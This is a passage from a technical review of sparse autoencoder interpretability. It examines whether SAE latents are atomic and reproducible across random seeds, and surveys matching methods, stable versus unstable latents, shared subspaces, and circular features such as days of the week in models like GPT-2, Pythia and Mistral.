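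The examples mostly involve words with several meanings. Without the penalty, one latent covered "too" in both "too hot" and "me too", while the jointly trained SAE had a separate latent for each meaning. On Gemma 2 9B, a latent for "cookies" split into one for baking and two for web browsers, and a latent for Adobe Flash split off from the one for "flash". The Gemma results are preliminary because the SAEs had not finished training when Levinson compared the settings. The new latents did not always have clearer descriptions. The original "too" latent scored 0.73, and its two replacements scored 0.68 and 0.17.

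Separating the two unrelated meanings of "cookies" is useful, but the Einstein latent has a different problem. It fires for one thing, and the complaint is that its direction contains others. An SAE could lower the penalty on such a latent by replacing it with separate latents for Einstein's parts, as it should under the combination reading. It could also keep the latent and turn its direction away from the parts, which would make the reconstruction less accurate. The higher reconstruction error is consistent with the SAE doing some of this. Levinson acknowledges that too strong a penalty drives directions apart even when their similarity reflects real structure in the data, and that Einstein may still belong in the dictionary.

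### Atomic for a purpose

One response is to define atomicity relative to an explanation, rather than treat it as something to discover in the network. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, define an atomic unit as one that an explanation uses directly, without dividing it further. "Einstein" might then be atomic in an explanation of how a model answers questions about physicists, while "German" might be the better unit for explaining how the model chooses which language to write in.

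The Atomic Interpretable Unit framework starts from a set of concepts that someone wants to use in explanations, and requires latents to match those concepts one to one. Four criteria follow from this: no two latents should stand for the same concept, every concept should have a latent, no latent should mix concepts, and no latent should go unused. A fifth criterion is that few latents should be active on any given input, because nobody can use an explanation with a thousand terms.

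Zhang and Wang then evaluated more than 600 SAEs, mostly on small models. They argue that researchers should pay most attention to dominant latents, which account for the largest share of the total activation on a typical input. To measure whether a latent stands for a single concept, they gave a language model a description of the latent and three texts, and asked it to rank the texts by how strongly they activate the latent. A random ranking is right one time in six. The model ranked all three texts correctly 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of latents, compared with 64.1% for the rest.

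That difference is small and did not appear in every type of SAE, but it is unwelcome because the latents that contribute most to the reconstruction are slightly harder to describe. It also appeared in tests on artificial data with known concepts, which did not rely on a language model to judge the answers. The dominant latents were more redundant too. In the typical SAE, they had about 1.6 times as many near-duplicates (latents with a decoder similarity above 0.7) as the average active latent.

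Some of these near-duplicates fire in different contexts, a pattern that Zhang and Wang call feature sharding. In an SAE with about 65,000 latents on Pythia-160M, one latent responded to "the" and another to possessive words such as "their" and "whose". Their decoder directions had a similarity of 0.74, but the latents fired together only 7 times in a sample where they fired 316 and 57 times respectively. Zhang and Wang then added each direction to the model's activations on 18 prompts where neither latent was active. Both directions made "aim" more likely on most prompts, and their effects across prompts were very similar.

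This comes closer to testing the computational sense than the meta-SAE experiments do, because it measures how the directions affect the model when it runs. The result suggests that the SAE split one effect on the network between two latents depending on context. But it covers only one pair, and two directions with a similarity of 0.74 are likely to have similar effects anyway. Zhang and Wang did find that the pair affected "aim" more strongly than control directions with low similarity did.

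Researchers must choose the concepts and how finely to divide them before they can use the five criteria to judge a dictionary, so the criteria alone don't give a canonical list of features. Two researchers who choose different levels of detail could each have a dictionary that meets all five criteria, one with a latent for Einstein and one without. Zhang and Wang note that one could in principle infer the right set of concepts for a real language model. This would work only if the SAE's size were already close to the true number of concepts and people could check the resulting latents, and they have not verified either condition.

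## Uniqueness: retraining with a different random seed

Even a dictionary of atomic units would not be canonical if another training run produced a different one. The direct test is to train two SAEs on the same activations, changing only the seed (the number that determines the random starting weights), and compare their dictionaries.

### When two dictionaries count as the same

The order of the latents does not matter, so latent 17 in one SAE may correspond to latent 20,408 in another. Comparing two SAEs therefore requires first working out which latents correspond.

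The simplest method is to take each latent in the first SAE and find its nearest neighbour in the second, usually by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions. Several latents can then end up with the same neighbour. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assigning workers to jobs, gives each latent a partner of its own and chooses the pairs so that their total similarity is as high as possible. Suppose each SAE has two latents, with these similarities:

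| | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| A2 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

B1 is the nearest neighbour of both A1 and A2. The Hungarian algorithm pairs A1 with B2 and A2 with B1, for a total similarity of 1.4, because the other arrangement totals 1.0. If a match requires a similarity of at least 0.7, the nearest-neighbour method finds a match for both A1 and A2, but the Hungarian method finds one only for A2.

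EleutherAI needed eight hours and more than 300 GB of memory to match two SAEs one-to-one, with 131,072 latents in each. The choice of matching method seems to matter little, though. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) got essentially the same share of matches with either method. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that about 98% of the latents matched by either method were matched by both.

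These studies count a pair as a match if its cosine similarity is at least 0.7, an angle of at most about 46 degrees. That is a loose standard in a plane, where one random direction in four lies that close to any given direction. The test would treat the two dictionaries for the colour circle as the same, even though they contain different colours, because red, lime, cyan and violet each lie 45 degrees from a colour in the other run's set, a similarity of 0.707.

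In hundreds of dimensions, chance matches are practically impossible. Two random directions in 512 dimensions have an average absolute similarity of about 0.035, according to Jedryszek and Crook (2026) in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, checked this with real dictionaries for Pythia-70M, a small language model with 512-dimensional activations. They applied a random rotation to one of two dictionaries, which preserves the angles within it but destroys any correspondence with the other. After the rotation, no latent had a match above 0.7.

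A similarity of 0.7 still leaves about half of the squared length of a latent's direction unexplained, so Lim and colleagues also compared when the latents fire. The activations of matched latents had a median correlation of 0.90, while a latent's second-best match had a median correlation of 0.03 or less. So the threshold seems to pick out real counterparts, at least in this model. It could still hide differences in how two SAEs divide up a continuous feature, because directions in the colour circle's plane match just as easily when the plane lies inside a much larger space.

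### Early signs of agreement

In an encouraging first result, Bricken and colleagues found that latents matched much better than neurons did across two separately trained models. This is a harder test than retraining an SAE on one model, since the models themselves could have learned different features. The two models' neurons do not correspond, so their SAEs' decoder directions can't be compared. The team instead ran both models on the same text and correlated the latents' activations. The base64 latent appeared so reliably that the team used its presence to check whether a training run had worked.

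They also examined whether latents that fire together have the same effect on predictions. These latents mostly helped with the same predictions when the team gave weight to the tokens that actually came next. Many had seemed to differ when the team compared their direct effects on the scores of all possible next tokens. By that measure, the two models' Arabic latents had an effect correlation of only 0.23, despite an activation correlation of 0.91. For another pair, the activation correlation was 0.98 and the effect correlation was negative. Both latents in that pair fire on an abbreviation for the journal PLOS ONE in citations such as "pone.0082392", and both predict the full stop that comes next. They differ only in their effects on tokens that were already implausible there.

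Bricken and colleagues called agreement between two models with the same design and training data "the most minimal version of universality one could hope for". The latents still differed a lot, since half of them had an activation correlation below 0.72 with their best match.

*Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* compared seeds only on GPT-2 Small, using nearest neighbours. Ordinary SAEs trained from two seeds learned similar latents. SAEs trained only to preserve the model's output learned quite different ones, which the paper presents as a sign that many sets of latents can produce the same output. Also training the SAEs to preserve the activations of later layers made their latents similar across seeds.

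Leask and colleagues found a close match for 94% of latents in SAEs of the same size, which is consistent with the results for ordinary SAEs. All of these studies used ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty.

### Changing only the seed

Paulo and Belrose found much less agreement between TopK SAEs. They trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents on the output of the sixth feedforward block of Pythia 160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. They ran the Hungarian algorithm twice, once on the encoder vectors and once on the decoder directions. They called a latent shared if both runs matched it to the same partner with a similarity of at least 0.7, and called the rest orphans. Only 42% of the latents were shared.

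The threshold affects this figure. Latents with the same partner in both matchings had an average similarity of 0.72, so many of them must have been close to the cutoff. The average for the others was 0.33. The researchers chose 0.7 because it excludes over 99% of the latents whose two partners differ. But even without the threshold, more than 30% of latents had different partners in the two matchings in SAEs with 131,072 latents.

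An earlier EleutherAI post reported a shared fraction of 53% using the same definition, model, dictionary size and amount of training data. The reason for the difference is unclear, so 42% is probably a rough figure.

Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs from other seeds and compared all 36 pairs. About 35% of the latents in a typical SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight. This fraction fell slowly as they added seeds, and the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero, which suggests that some latents would remain unmatched however many seeds they added.

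If every latent had the same 42% chance of a match in each comparison, only about 1% would have gone unmatched in all eight (0.58⁸). Some latents must therefore recur in nearly every run and others in almost none. Gerasimov and colleagues later confirmed this split with 96 runs.

The largest model that Paulo and Belrose tested was Llama 3 8B. Two SAEs with 131,072 latents, trained on one of its feedforward blocks, shared only 30% of them. In further tests, mostly on Pythia 160M, they varied one setting at a time:

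- Larger dictionaries had less overlap between seeds.
- Allowing more latents to be active at once also reduced the overlap.
- Longer training increased it.
- Overlap was roughly constant across the middle layers and lower in the earlier layers and the last one.

Overlap also depended on the type of SAE. On GPT-2, SAEs trained with an L1 penalty overlapped more than TopK SAEs, even at the same sparsity. This probably explains much of the conflict with the earlier results. Paulo and Belrose also point out that the earlier SAEs had fewer latents, but that is a weaker explanation. The dictionaries in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* started with 46,080 latents, and about 26,000 were still firing in the SAE that the paper examined most closely.

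EleutherAI had suspected that the runs differed because different latents absorbed different general features. The later tests suggest that this is not the main cause, because absorption gets worse with sparser codes and longer training, yet both increased the overlap between runs.

Lim and colleagues found the same effect of the number of active latents on Pythia-70M. They trained three SAEs with 8,192 latents at each setting and called a latent stable if it had a match in both of the other runs. After a billion tokens of training, the results for one of the three seeds were:

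| Active latents per token | Latents that fire regularly | Stable latents |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 97.3% | 64.2% |
| 128 | 89.4% | 55.7% |
| 256 | 21.4% | 3.4% |

Many latents in the last row rarely or never fire, but even among those that fire regularly, only about 16% were stable.

All of these figures could be too high, because every run used the data in the same order. Lim and colleagues think this probably makes the SAEs easier to match, but they did not test whether the agreement holds when the order differs.

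### Interpretable orphans

Paulo and Belrose tested whether orphans mean anything, because if they were just noise, the shared latents might still be a reproducible core. They had a language model describe each latent from examples, then use the description to judge which of 200 new texts activate the latent. Half of the texts did, so guessing would score 0.5. The average score was 0.72. Latents that recurred in more runs tended to score higher, but a significant fraction of those found in only one run also scored high.

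One orphan responds to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865. Its assigned partner in the other SAE responds to characters inside longer words, often in languages other than English, and the two have a similarity of only 0.10. Another orphan responds to "the" and other common words in legal text, and its description scored 0.91. The researchers chose these pairs because the description scored well in one run and badly in the other, so they do not show how common such orphans are.

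A single training run therefore seems to leave out some patterns that people can recognise, but these may not all be features the network uses. Heap et al. (2026), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, found that high average scores of this kind do not guarantee that an SAE has recovered anything the network learned. An orphan's pattern may also be present in the other run in a different form. Splitting produces narrow latents like the one for common words in legal text, and another SAE might cover the same words by dividing them up differently.

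### The Gemma Scope seed

Agreement between SAEs can also be misleading if they start from the same weights. Paulo and Belrose warn that this may affect Gemma Scope, which many of the studies above rely on. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told them privately that every SAE in the collection used the same seed.

If two SAEs of the same size start from the same weights, each latent begins with the same direction in both. Training may not fully remove the influence of that direction, particularly for latents that rarely fire. The two versions of a latent could then stay similar even if nothing in the network makes them so.

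Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov used the Hungarian algorithm to match Gemma Scope latents between neighbouring layers. Paulo and Belrose think the positive results probably depend on the SAEs sharing a seed. Finding out how much would require training new SAEs from different seeds and repeating the comparison.

The problem does not affect measurements made within a single SAE, such as how often its latents absorb first-letter features. It is harder to tell whether it affects comparisons of different dictionary sizes, including stitching on Gemma Scope. A larger SAE needs extra starting weights, but some of its other starting weights could be the same as the smaller SAE's.

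### Why runs might disagree

Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE provides a useful way to divide up the activations, rather than a universal list of the features a model uses. This is a fair conclusion about SAEs, but the model could still have a unique set of features that SAEs fail to find. To judge whether it does, we need to know why runs with different seeds disagree.

Runs with different seeds can disagree because several dictionaries are equally good. Suppose objects have a colour, a shape and a size, with three equally common values each, and an SAE has 12 latents. It can use nine latents for the combinations of two attributes and three for the remaining attribute. The loss is the same whichever two attributes are combined. Runs that end up with different pairs will disagree however long they train. A larger dictionary has room for more combinations, so there may be even more ways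 to disagree. With continuous features such as hue, however, a larger dictionary increases the measured overlap, because more latents around the circle leave smaller gaps and each latent's nearest neighbour in the other run gets closer.

The disagreement may also come from **poor optimisation**, where one dictionary is better than all the others but training fails to reach it. Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to the SAE's loss function, which has many local optima, or solutions that no small change can improve. This doesn't distinguish poor optimisation from the previous explanation, because the optima could be equally good. In the conference version of their paper, Paulo and Belrose (2026) add that TopK may make training harder because it is discontinuous. If the smallest activation TopK keeps is 1.00 and the largest it discards is 0.99, a tiny change in the weights can swap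 their order, so the first latent drops to zero and the second jumps from zero to about 1.

Longer training should increase the overlap between the runs' features if the runs are unfinished, but not if they are stuck in poor optima. With the same amount of training, a larger dictionary should reduce the overlap, because each latent has fewer examples to learn from.

**The dictionary may be too small.** If the network has far more features than the SAE has latents, each run could learn a different sample of those features. Longer training should then make little difference, unless it helps the SAE pick the most valuable ones. A dictionary large enough to hold every feature should increase the overlap between runs, but the overlap could fall at first as the dictionary grows.

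Suppose every run learns the same core of common features and draws the rest of its dictionary at random from a pool of rarer ones. The Pythia 160M figures (42% shared between two runs and about 35% found in only one of nine) fit a core that takes up about 38% of the dictionary, with a 7% chance that each remaining latent recurs in another run. About 20,000 latents would then come from a pool of roughly 290,000 rare features. Doubling the dictionary would lower the overlap to about 34%, because the core would make up less of it. Doubling it again, to 131,072 latents, would raise the overlap to about 46%.

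EleutherAI tested dictionaries up to that size and reported that the overlap between seeds kept falling as the dictionaries grew. A fixed pool of 290,000 features therefore fits these results poorly, unless the larger SAEs needed more than the 8 billion tokens they were trained on. A much larger pool is harder to rule out.

| Explanation | Overlap with longer training | Overlap with more latents |
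|---|---|---|
| Several equally good dictionaries | No lasting change | Lower for rival combinations, higher for continuous features |
| Poor optimisation | Higher if runs are unfinished, unchanged if they are stuck | Lower with the same amount of training |
| Dictionary too small | Little change | Higher eventually, perhaps after a fall |
| Result for TopK SAEs | Higher | Lower |

Unfinished training fits both results best. Lim and colleagues trained SAEs with 64 active latents and classified their stability, leaving out latents that rarely fired or that matched in only one of the two other runs. Of the rest, 15% were stable after 50 million tokens and 76% after a billion. But the overall share of stable latents followed an S-shaped curve, so the gains may have been slowing. Paulo and Belrose trained their SAEs for Pythia 160M on eight times as much data, and most of the latents were still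 orphans.

Unfinished training also does not obviously explain why overlap falls when more latents can be active at once, whereas the existence of several equally good dictionaries does. In a space of 512 dimensions, almost any dictionary of 8,192 directions could in principle reconstruct every activation exactly if 512 latents could be active together, so reconstruction error would not favor one dictionary over another. Allowing 256 active latents goes a good part of the way towards that situation.

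Jedryszek and Crook also think that sparsity alone does not determine a single solution. They added a small penalty on the size of the SAE's weights and trained TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M from three seeds. Among latents that survived training, the fraction shared across seeds under Paulo and Belrose's strict test rose from less than 2% to about 35%. But the penalty eliminated most of the latents, in one case leaving 1,699 out of 16,384. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the improvement came from the smaller dictionary, but they did not train an ordinary SAE of that size to check. If they are right, the result would fit the idea of a common core, since a smaller dictionary would have fewer latents left over for rare features.

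Without the penalty, fewer than 10% of the latents had a decoder match above 0.7, while Lim and colleagues found that 64% had a match in both other runs, on the same layer of the same model. The dictionaries differed in size by a factor of two, and the training methods also differed. The overlap between seeds therefore depends heavily on how researchers train the SAE, so low overlap is weak evidence that the network lacks a unique set of features.

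Song, Muhamed and colleagues argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders* that researchers should routinely report consistency between runs alongside reconstruction and sparsity. Their own consistency score reached 0.80. An average that high can occur even when many latents are orphans. In the SAEs that Lim and colleagues trained with 64 active latents, the average similarity to the best match was 0.79, but more than a third of the latents were not stable.

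A better test would increase the training data along with the dictionary size and compare the losses of the finished runs. If runs with equally low losses still disagreed, poor optimisation would be a less likely cause. If the runs are dividing up the same material in different ways, the orphans from different runs should also cover the same part of the activation space. Gerasimov and colleagues found that they largely do.

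## Why some latents do not recur across runs

Gerasimov and colleagues compared far more runs than anyone else, training 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2 Small. Each SAE had 16,384 latents, of which 64 could be active on a token. All the SAEs saw the same billion tokens in the same order, so only their starting weights differed. With that many runs, each latent can have a reappearance probability, which is the share of the other 95 SAEs that contain a latent with a decoder similarity to it of at least 0.7.

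The average probability was about 0.75. The team called a latent stable if its probability was at least 95% and unstable if it was at most 5%. By this standard, 52% of latents were stable and 10% were unstable. The other 38% fell in between and must average about 0.6 to give the overall mean.

### How much the unstable latents matter

Unstable latents mostly respond to fragments of words, such as "wr" at the start of a word. Stable ones more often respond to phrases and constructions, such as "no longer" or "so as to". The word "substring" appeared in 39% of a language model's descriptions of unstable latents, compared with 11% for stable ones. After seeing 100 labelled descriptions, GPT-5 classified another 100 as stable or unstable with 88% accuracy.

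To find out how much the unstable latents contribute, the team switched off random sets of latents and measured the damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions when it ran on that reconstruction. Unstable latents fire less often than stable ones (on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44%), so the team switched off four unstable latents for every stable one. Together, four unstable latents fire about 1.6 times as often as one stable latent, but switching off the stable latents still did much more damage on both measures.

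Unstable latents make up only a small part of a typical activation. There are about 1,600 of them, each firing on 0.18% of tokens, so they account for roughly 3 of the 64 latents active on a token, while stable latents account for about 38. These are averages over ordinary text, so little can be inferred from them about latents that matter only on rare tokens.

### Stability depends on the type of SAE

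Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the comparison with other types of SAE on the same layer, always with 16,384 latents:

| Type | Active latents | Variance explained | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 91 | 85.6% | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 11.8% | 49.9% |
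| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 3.8% | 60.2% |

(HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work at several values of *k*. BatchTopK gave almost the same results as TopK.)

The paper describes a trade-off between stability and reconstruction. SAEs trained with an L1 penalty fit this pattern: they are the most stable and reconstruct the activations worst. But reconstruction quality does not fully determine stability. The JumpReLU SAE and the TopK SAE with 80 active latents explain the same share of the variance, yet the JumpReLU SAE has a third as many unstable latents. All of these SAEs describe the same layer of GPT-2, so the share of unstable latents must depend at least partly on the training method and cannot be a measurement of how much of GPT-2 is ambiguous.

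Longer training removes only some of the instability. When the team varied the training data from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the unstable share fell at first and then levelled off near 8%, while the stable share kept rising slowly. Unfinished training may therefore explain why many latents recur in some runs and not others, but it is a poor explanation for those that almost never recur. The plateau is consistent with runs settling on different but equally good dictionaries or getting stuck in different poor ones.

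In other models and layers, the share of unstable latents in TopK SAEs ranged from 0.5% (layer 18 of Gemma 2 2B) to 47% (layer 7 of Pythia 160M). Dictionary size had no consistent effect. Quadrupling the dictionary from 16,384 to 65,536 latents raised the unstable share from 6% to 47% on that Pythia layer but lowered it from 22% to 9% on layer 4 of GPT-2. The decline in overlap that EleutherAI saw in larger dictionaries therefore does not hold in general.

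### A network that has learned nothing

SAEs might agree across runs because of how they are trained, regardless of what the activations contain. To check, Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights. The share of stable latents fell sharply and most latents were unstable, over a wide range of similarity thresholds. Descriptions of these latents could still score well, as Heap et al. had found for random networks, so checking for recurrence reveals a problem that description scores don't.

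This control is good evidence that stable latents reflect something GPT-2 learned in training, but it does not show that each stable latent is one of GPT-2's basic units. In the earlier example with nine latents for combinations such as "blue square", every run produced the same dictionary, yet none of its latents was atomic.

### Different axes for the same space

Gerasimov and colleagues propose that unstable latents are often different choices of axes for the same part of the activation space. Suppose one run describes a plane with the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another uses (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6). The point (1, 2) has coordinates 1 and 2 in the first run and 2.2 and 0.4 in the second, and both pairs describe it exactly. The direction (1, 0) has similarities of only 0.6 and −0.8 with the second run's directions, so by the usual test it has no match. Both runs still describe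 the whole plane, because their directions are different *bases* for the same *subspace*, the set of points that their weighted sums can reach.

The example needs one correction. An SAE's activations cannot be negative, so each run would also need the opposite directions to cover the whole plane, and (1, 0) would then match (0.8, −0.6). In a plane, each direction from one run is always within 45 degrees of a direction from the other, a similarity of at least about 0.71, which is just enough to count as a match. In three dimensions, the directions may have no match at all. For example, (2, 2, −1)/3, (−1, 2, 2)/3 and (2, −1, 2)/3 are at right angles to each other, and none has a similarity above 0.67 with any of the ordinary axes or their opposites.

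If the proposal is right, unstable latents should spread over fewer dimensions than the same number of stable ones, and those dimensions should be the same in every run. The team measured the spread with the effective rank, which is 768 when directions spread evenly over all of GPT-2 Small's dimensions and falls as they concentrate in fewer. The effective rank was about 450 to 500 for unstable latents, depending on the cutoff, and about 620 for stable ones. The subspace that best fitted one run's unstable latents fitted another run's almost as well. A simple classifier trained to recognise one SAE's unstable latents by their decoder directions was nearly as accurate on another SAE.

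Unstable latents tend to come from a particular region that is much the same from run to run. But this region is very large. A plane has only two dimensions and might plausibly be described with different axes in two runs, whereas this region has 450 dimensions, more than half of the whole space. Even a random subspace of that size would capture about 59% of the squared length of a typical direction. The region might consist of many small planes, each with its own choice of axes, or it might have no such structure, and the effective rank does not show which.

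The team also tested the mechanism on artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty features had their own directions, and the other 20 lay in one plane. Each data point was the sum of eight features. TopK SAEs recovered the first 80 almost perfectly from every seed. For the 20 in the plane, the reappearance probability was only about 0.25, and the latents matched the true features poorly. As a group, these latents still overlapped across seeds more than expected by chance.

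The figure of 0.25 is lower than the plane alone would explain. If each run had scattered 20 latents around the plane, nearly every latent would have been within 45 degrees of one in any other run and so counted as matched. Many of the latents probably pointed partly out of the plane.

The unstable latents differed between runs even though the 20 features were real and the data contained enough information to find them. The team took data points on which just one unstable latent fired, added that latent's contribution back to the SAE's error, and grouped the results into 20 clusters. The centres of the clusters were much closer to the true features than the latents had been. This method is only a diagnostic, since it requires knowing that there are 20 features to find, and putting the improved directions back into the SAE did not improve its reconstruction.

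Gerasimov and colleagues do not claim that this explains every unstable latent in a real model. They also note that the similarity threshold and the 5% cutoff affect which latents count as stable. They have some evidence that the unstable directions are useful. When they pooled frequently recurring latents from several runs into a new SAE and trained it briefly, some of the latents moved to directions that recur less often.

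### Crowded latents recur more often

Lim and colleagues found that latents with many close neighbours tend to recur more across runs. They had expected the opposite, as one might if freedom to choose axes causes instability. They measured crowding as a latent's average similarity to its ten nearest neighbours in the same SAE. In pairs of one stable and one unstable latent from their Pythia-70M SAEs, the stable one was more crowded about 82% of the time. How often the latents fired was a much weaker predictor, at 61%. On GPT-2 Small, crowding was still the best single predictor they tested, at 70%.

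When latents in crowded regions match across runs, they seem to be the same latents, and not just any direction from a shared subspace. A latent in a crowded region could match by luck, because another run is likely to have something nearby. But the activations of matched latents agreed most closely in these regions. Lim and colleagues found a median correlation of 0.95 in the most crowded tenth and 0.87 in the most isolated tenth, compared with 0.90 overall.

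The two papers disagree less than this suggests. Lim and colleagues examined the firing of latents that have matches, while Gerasimov's team was explaining the latents that don't. A shared region also need not be crowded, since 1,600 directions can lie far apart in 450 or more dimensions. The result does count against the simplest explanation, that runs make arbitrary choices in the dense parts of a dictionary. Lim and colleagues suggest that dense regions hold important concepts, which require many latents in every run.

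Few latents were stable when 256 could be active at once, even with a threshold based on chance similarities for each setting instead of the fixed threshold of 0.7. With the adjusted threshold, 13% to 15% of the latents matched, compared with 66% to 84% in the SAEs with 64 or 128 active latents. Having so many active latents may leave an SAE free to choose different axes almost anywhere, which would be the subspace account on the largest possible scale. But 69% of the latents were dead, so training may simply have gone badly.

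### Weekdays on a circle

For some properties, the network may not have a preferred set of axes. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for features that need at least two dimensions. They call a feature irreducible if no rotation or shift of its coordinates splits it into independent parts, or into parts that never occur together. Latitude and longitude, for example, would not qualify if they varied independently, because they could then be two separate features. Real data satisfy the definition only to a degree, so they measured how close each candidate came.

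Engels et al. grouped the latents of existing SAEs by decoder similarity and then reconstructed activations from one group at a time. In GPT-2 Small, the days of the week lay around a circle in calendar order when reconstructed from one group. Other groups gave similar circles for the months and for the years of the twentieth century. Mistral 7B, a larger model, also had circles for days and months.

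No single latent represents the whole circle, and the sparsity penalty helps to explain why. If the seven days are spaced equally around a circle of radius 1, with Monday on an axis, four latents can reconstruct every day exactly, one for each direction along the two axes. But six of the seven days need two latents at once, and the activations sum to 1.27 on average across all seven. If each day has its own latent, only one fires, at strength 1. This lowers the sparsity penalty and takes only three more latents, so the SAE tends to learn many latents that point to different places on the circle.

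Engels and colleagues also tested whether models use the circle, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. GPT-2 answered only 8, so a model can have the circle without being able to do the task. They then changed the position on the circle from one day to another and replaced the rest of the activation with its average over all the prompts. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation did.

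The plane researchers found by grouping Mistral's latents worked nearly as well in this test as one fitted directly to the weekday prompts. It also worked two layers earlier, where the directly fitted plane from the same layer had no useful effect. The researchers had used a group of latents to find something the network uses, although no single latent in the group corresponded to it.

It is less certain whether the space between the days represents anything. Engels and colleagues found that "very late on Monday" moved Mistral's activation a little towards Tuesday, as it should if the circle represents continuous time. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026), which tested this mainly in Llama 3.1 8B, concluded that the days behave more like seven separate states. Clock times moved the activation by at most about 6 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees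 apart. Irrelevant phrases such as "notably dusty" moved it about as far as clock times did.

They also gave the model prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and moved the activation halfway to a neighbouring day. The predicted hour changed by about a minute. Moving the activation equally far in a direction off the circle, one that separated "early" from "late", changed the prediction by one to two hours. Gupta and colleagues do not dismiss the circular arrangement. They point out that days are discrete to begin with. A continuous concept such as colour might behave differently.

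If the model uses only seven positions on a circle, those positions determine where the latent for each day of the week should point, so different runs are likely to learn the same latents. But if the model uses every position on the circle, nothing determines where one latent's share should end and the next one's begin, so different runs may divide it differently.

### Spanning and tiling

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways for an SAE to represent a curved family of points, such as a circle. The SAE can *span* the family with a few latents that are active throughout and together can represent every point, or *tile* it with many latents that each cover a small part.

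Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of SAE on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B and examined families such as colours, temperatures and years. Reconstruction kept improving with many more latents than were needed to span each family, so no compact group of latents accounted for it. Many latents with overlapping ranges each contributed to the reconstruction, which Bhalla and colleagues call dilution. Among the latents for years, some fired on years with the same last digit and others on years in the same decade.

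Sparsity affects which of these happens. On artificial data made from 48 known shapes, such as circles, spheres and spirals, SAEs came closest to spanning at an intermediate number of active latents. SAEs with fewer active latents broke the shapes into pieces, and those with more diluted them.

Tiling allows many equally good dictionaries, as the colour circle showed, and adding latents does not change this. Suppose an SAE's latents are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1 and it uses one at a time. The average squared error falls from 0.18 with 4 latents to 0.05 with 8 and 0.013 with 16, but rotating all the latents together still does not change the error.

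This also looks just like feature splitting. As the dictionary grows, a latent for red is replaced by one for orange-red and one for purplish red. On a continuous circle of hues, these narrower latents only cover shorter arcs, and the next doubling of the dictionary will divide them again. A researcher could mistake them for finer features that the small dictionary had lumped together.

Bhalla and colleagues suggest that such alternatives explain why dictionaries differ between runs. For a circle, they cannot produce orphans, because even unrelated tilings pass the usual matching test, as the two sets of four colours did. The dictionaries would still differ in when their latents fire, because matched latents would share between half and all of their hues, and three-quarters on average.

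If hues come up on only a small share of tokens, the correlation between matched latents would be about the same as this overlap, roughly 0.75. Lim's team found a correlation of 0.90, and higher ones in crowded regions, where one would expect tiles. This suggests that most of the recurring latents in Pythia-70M are more like the weekdays, with definite positions that each run can find, than like arbitrary arcs of a continuous circle.

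Tiling could still produce orphans in families that curve through many dimensions. On a circle, a few latents are enough for every point to lie within 45 degrees of one. But the number needed grows very quickly with the number of dimensions, and a dictionary may not have enough latents to cover such a family that closely.

Other evidence supports the idea that a family's shape can be more reproducible than the latents that describe it. When Bhalla and colleagues compared different types of SAE, the decoder directions corresponded only weakly, but the activation patterns on the points of a given family corresponded closely. Some of this agreement is unavoidable, because any two SAEs that reconstruct the points accurately must preserve their arrangement. The comparison was also between types of SAE, so it is weaker evidence about SAEs that differ only in seed.

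These families are hard to find from the latents. Grouping latents by decoder direction, as Engels and colleagues did, can miss those that cover distant parts of the same family. Bhalla's team had more success with a statistical model of which latents fire together and which exclude each other. It recovered the families for colour and temperature, and found an unexpected one for degrees of uncertainty in scientific measurements. The team still considers this method an unreliable workaround, because many latents belong to several families at once.

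### The latent or the subspace

In the GPT-2 SAEs, about half of the latents appear to be individually reproducible. For the rest, the subspace they span may be unique, with the latents being only one way of describing it. The smaller the subspace, the more informative this claim is. Any two SAEs that reconstruct GPT-2 Small's activations well share the full 768-dimensional space, so sharing it provides no information about the model's features.

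The weekday plane in Mistral 7B takes up only two of 4,096 dimensions, and moving an activation within it changes the model's answer predictably. This makes the plane a better candidate for a unit the network uses than any of the latents that point into it. By contrast, the region that holds GPT-2's unstable latents has hundreds of dimensions. Nobody has shown that the network uses this region as a unit, and calling it reproducible mainly tells us where the runs disagree.

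For those latents, neither the individual direction nor the region gives a usable list of features, though such a list may still exist. In the artificial data with 20 features in a plane, the SAEs reproduced the plane better than they reproduced the individual features. Someone who saw only the SAEs could easily have concluded that the data contained just a plane, with no distinct features in it.

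## When a unique dictionary exists and whether training finds it

The SAEs in that experiment missed 20 features that were in the data. We can blame the SAEs for this only if the data determine those features. Mathematicians were studying whether data determine a sparse dictionary long before anyone trained an SAE on a language model.

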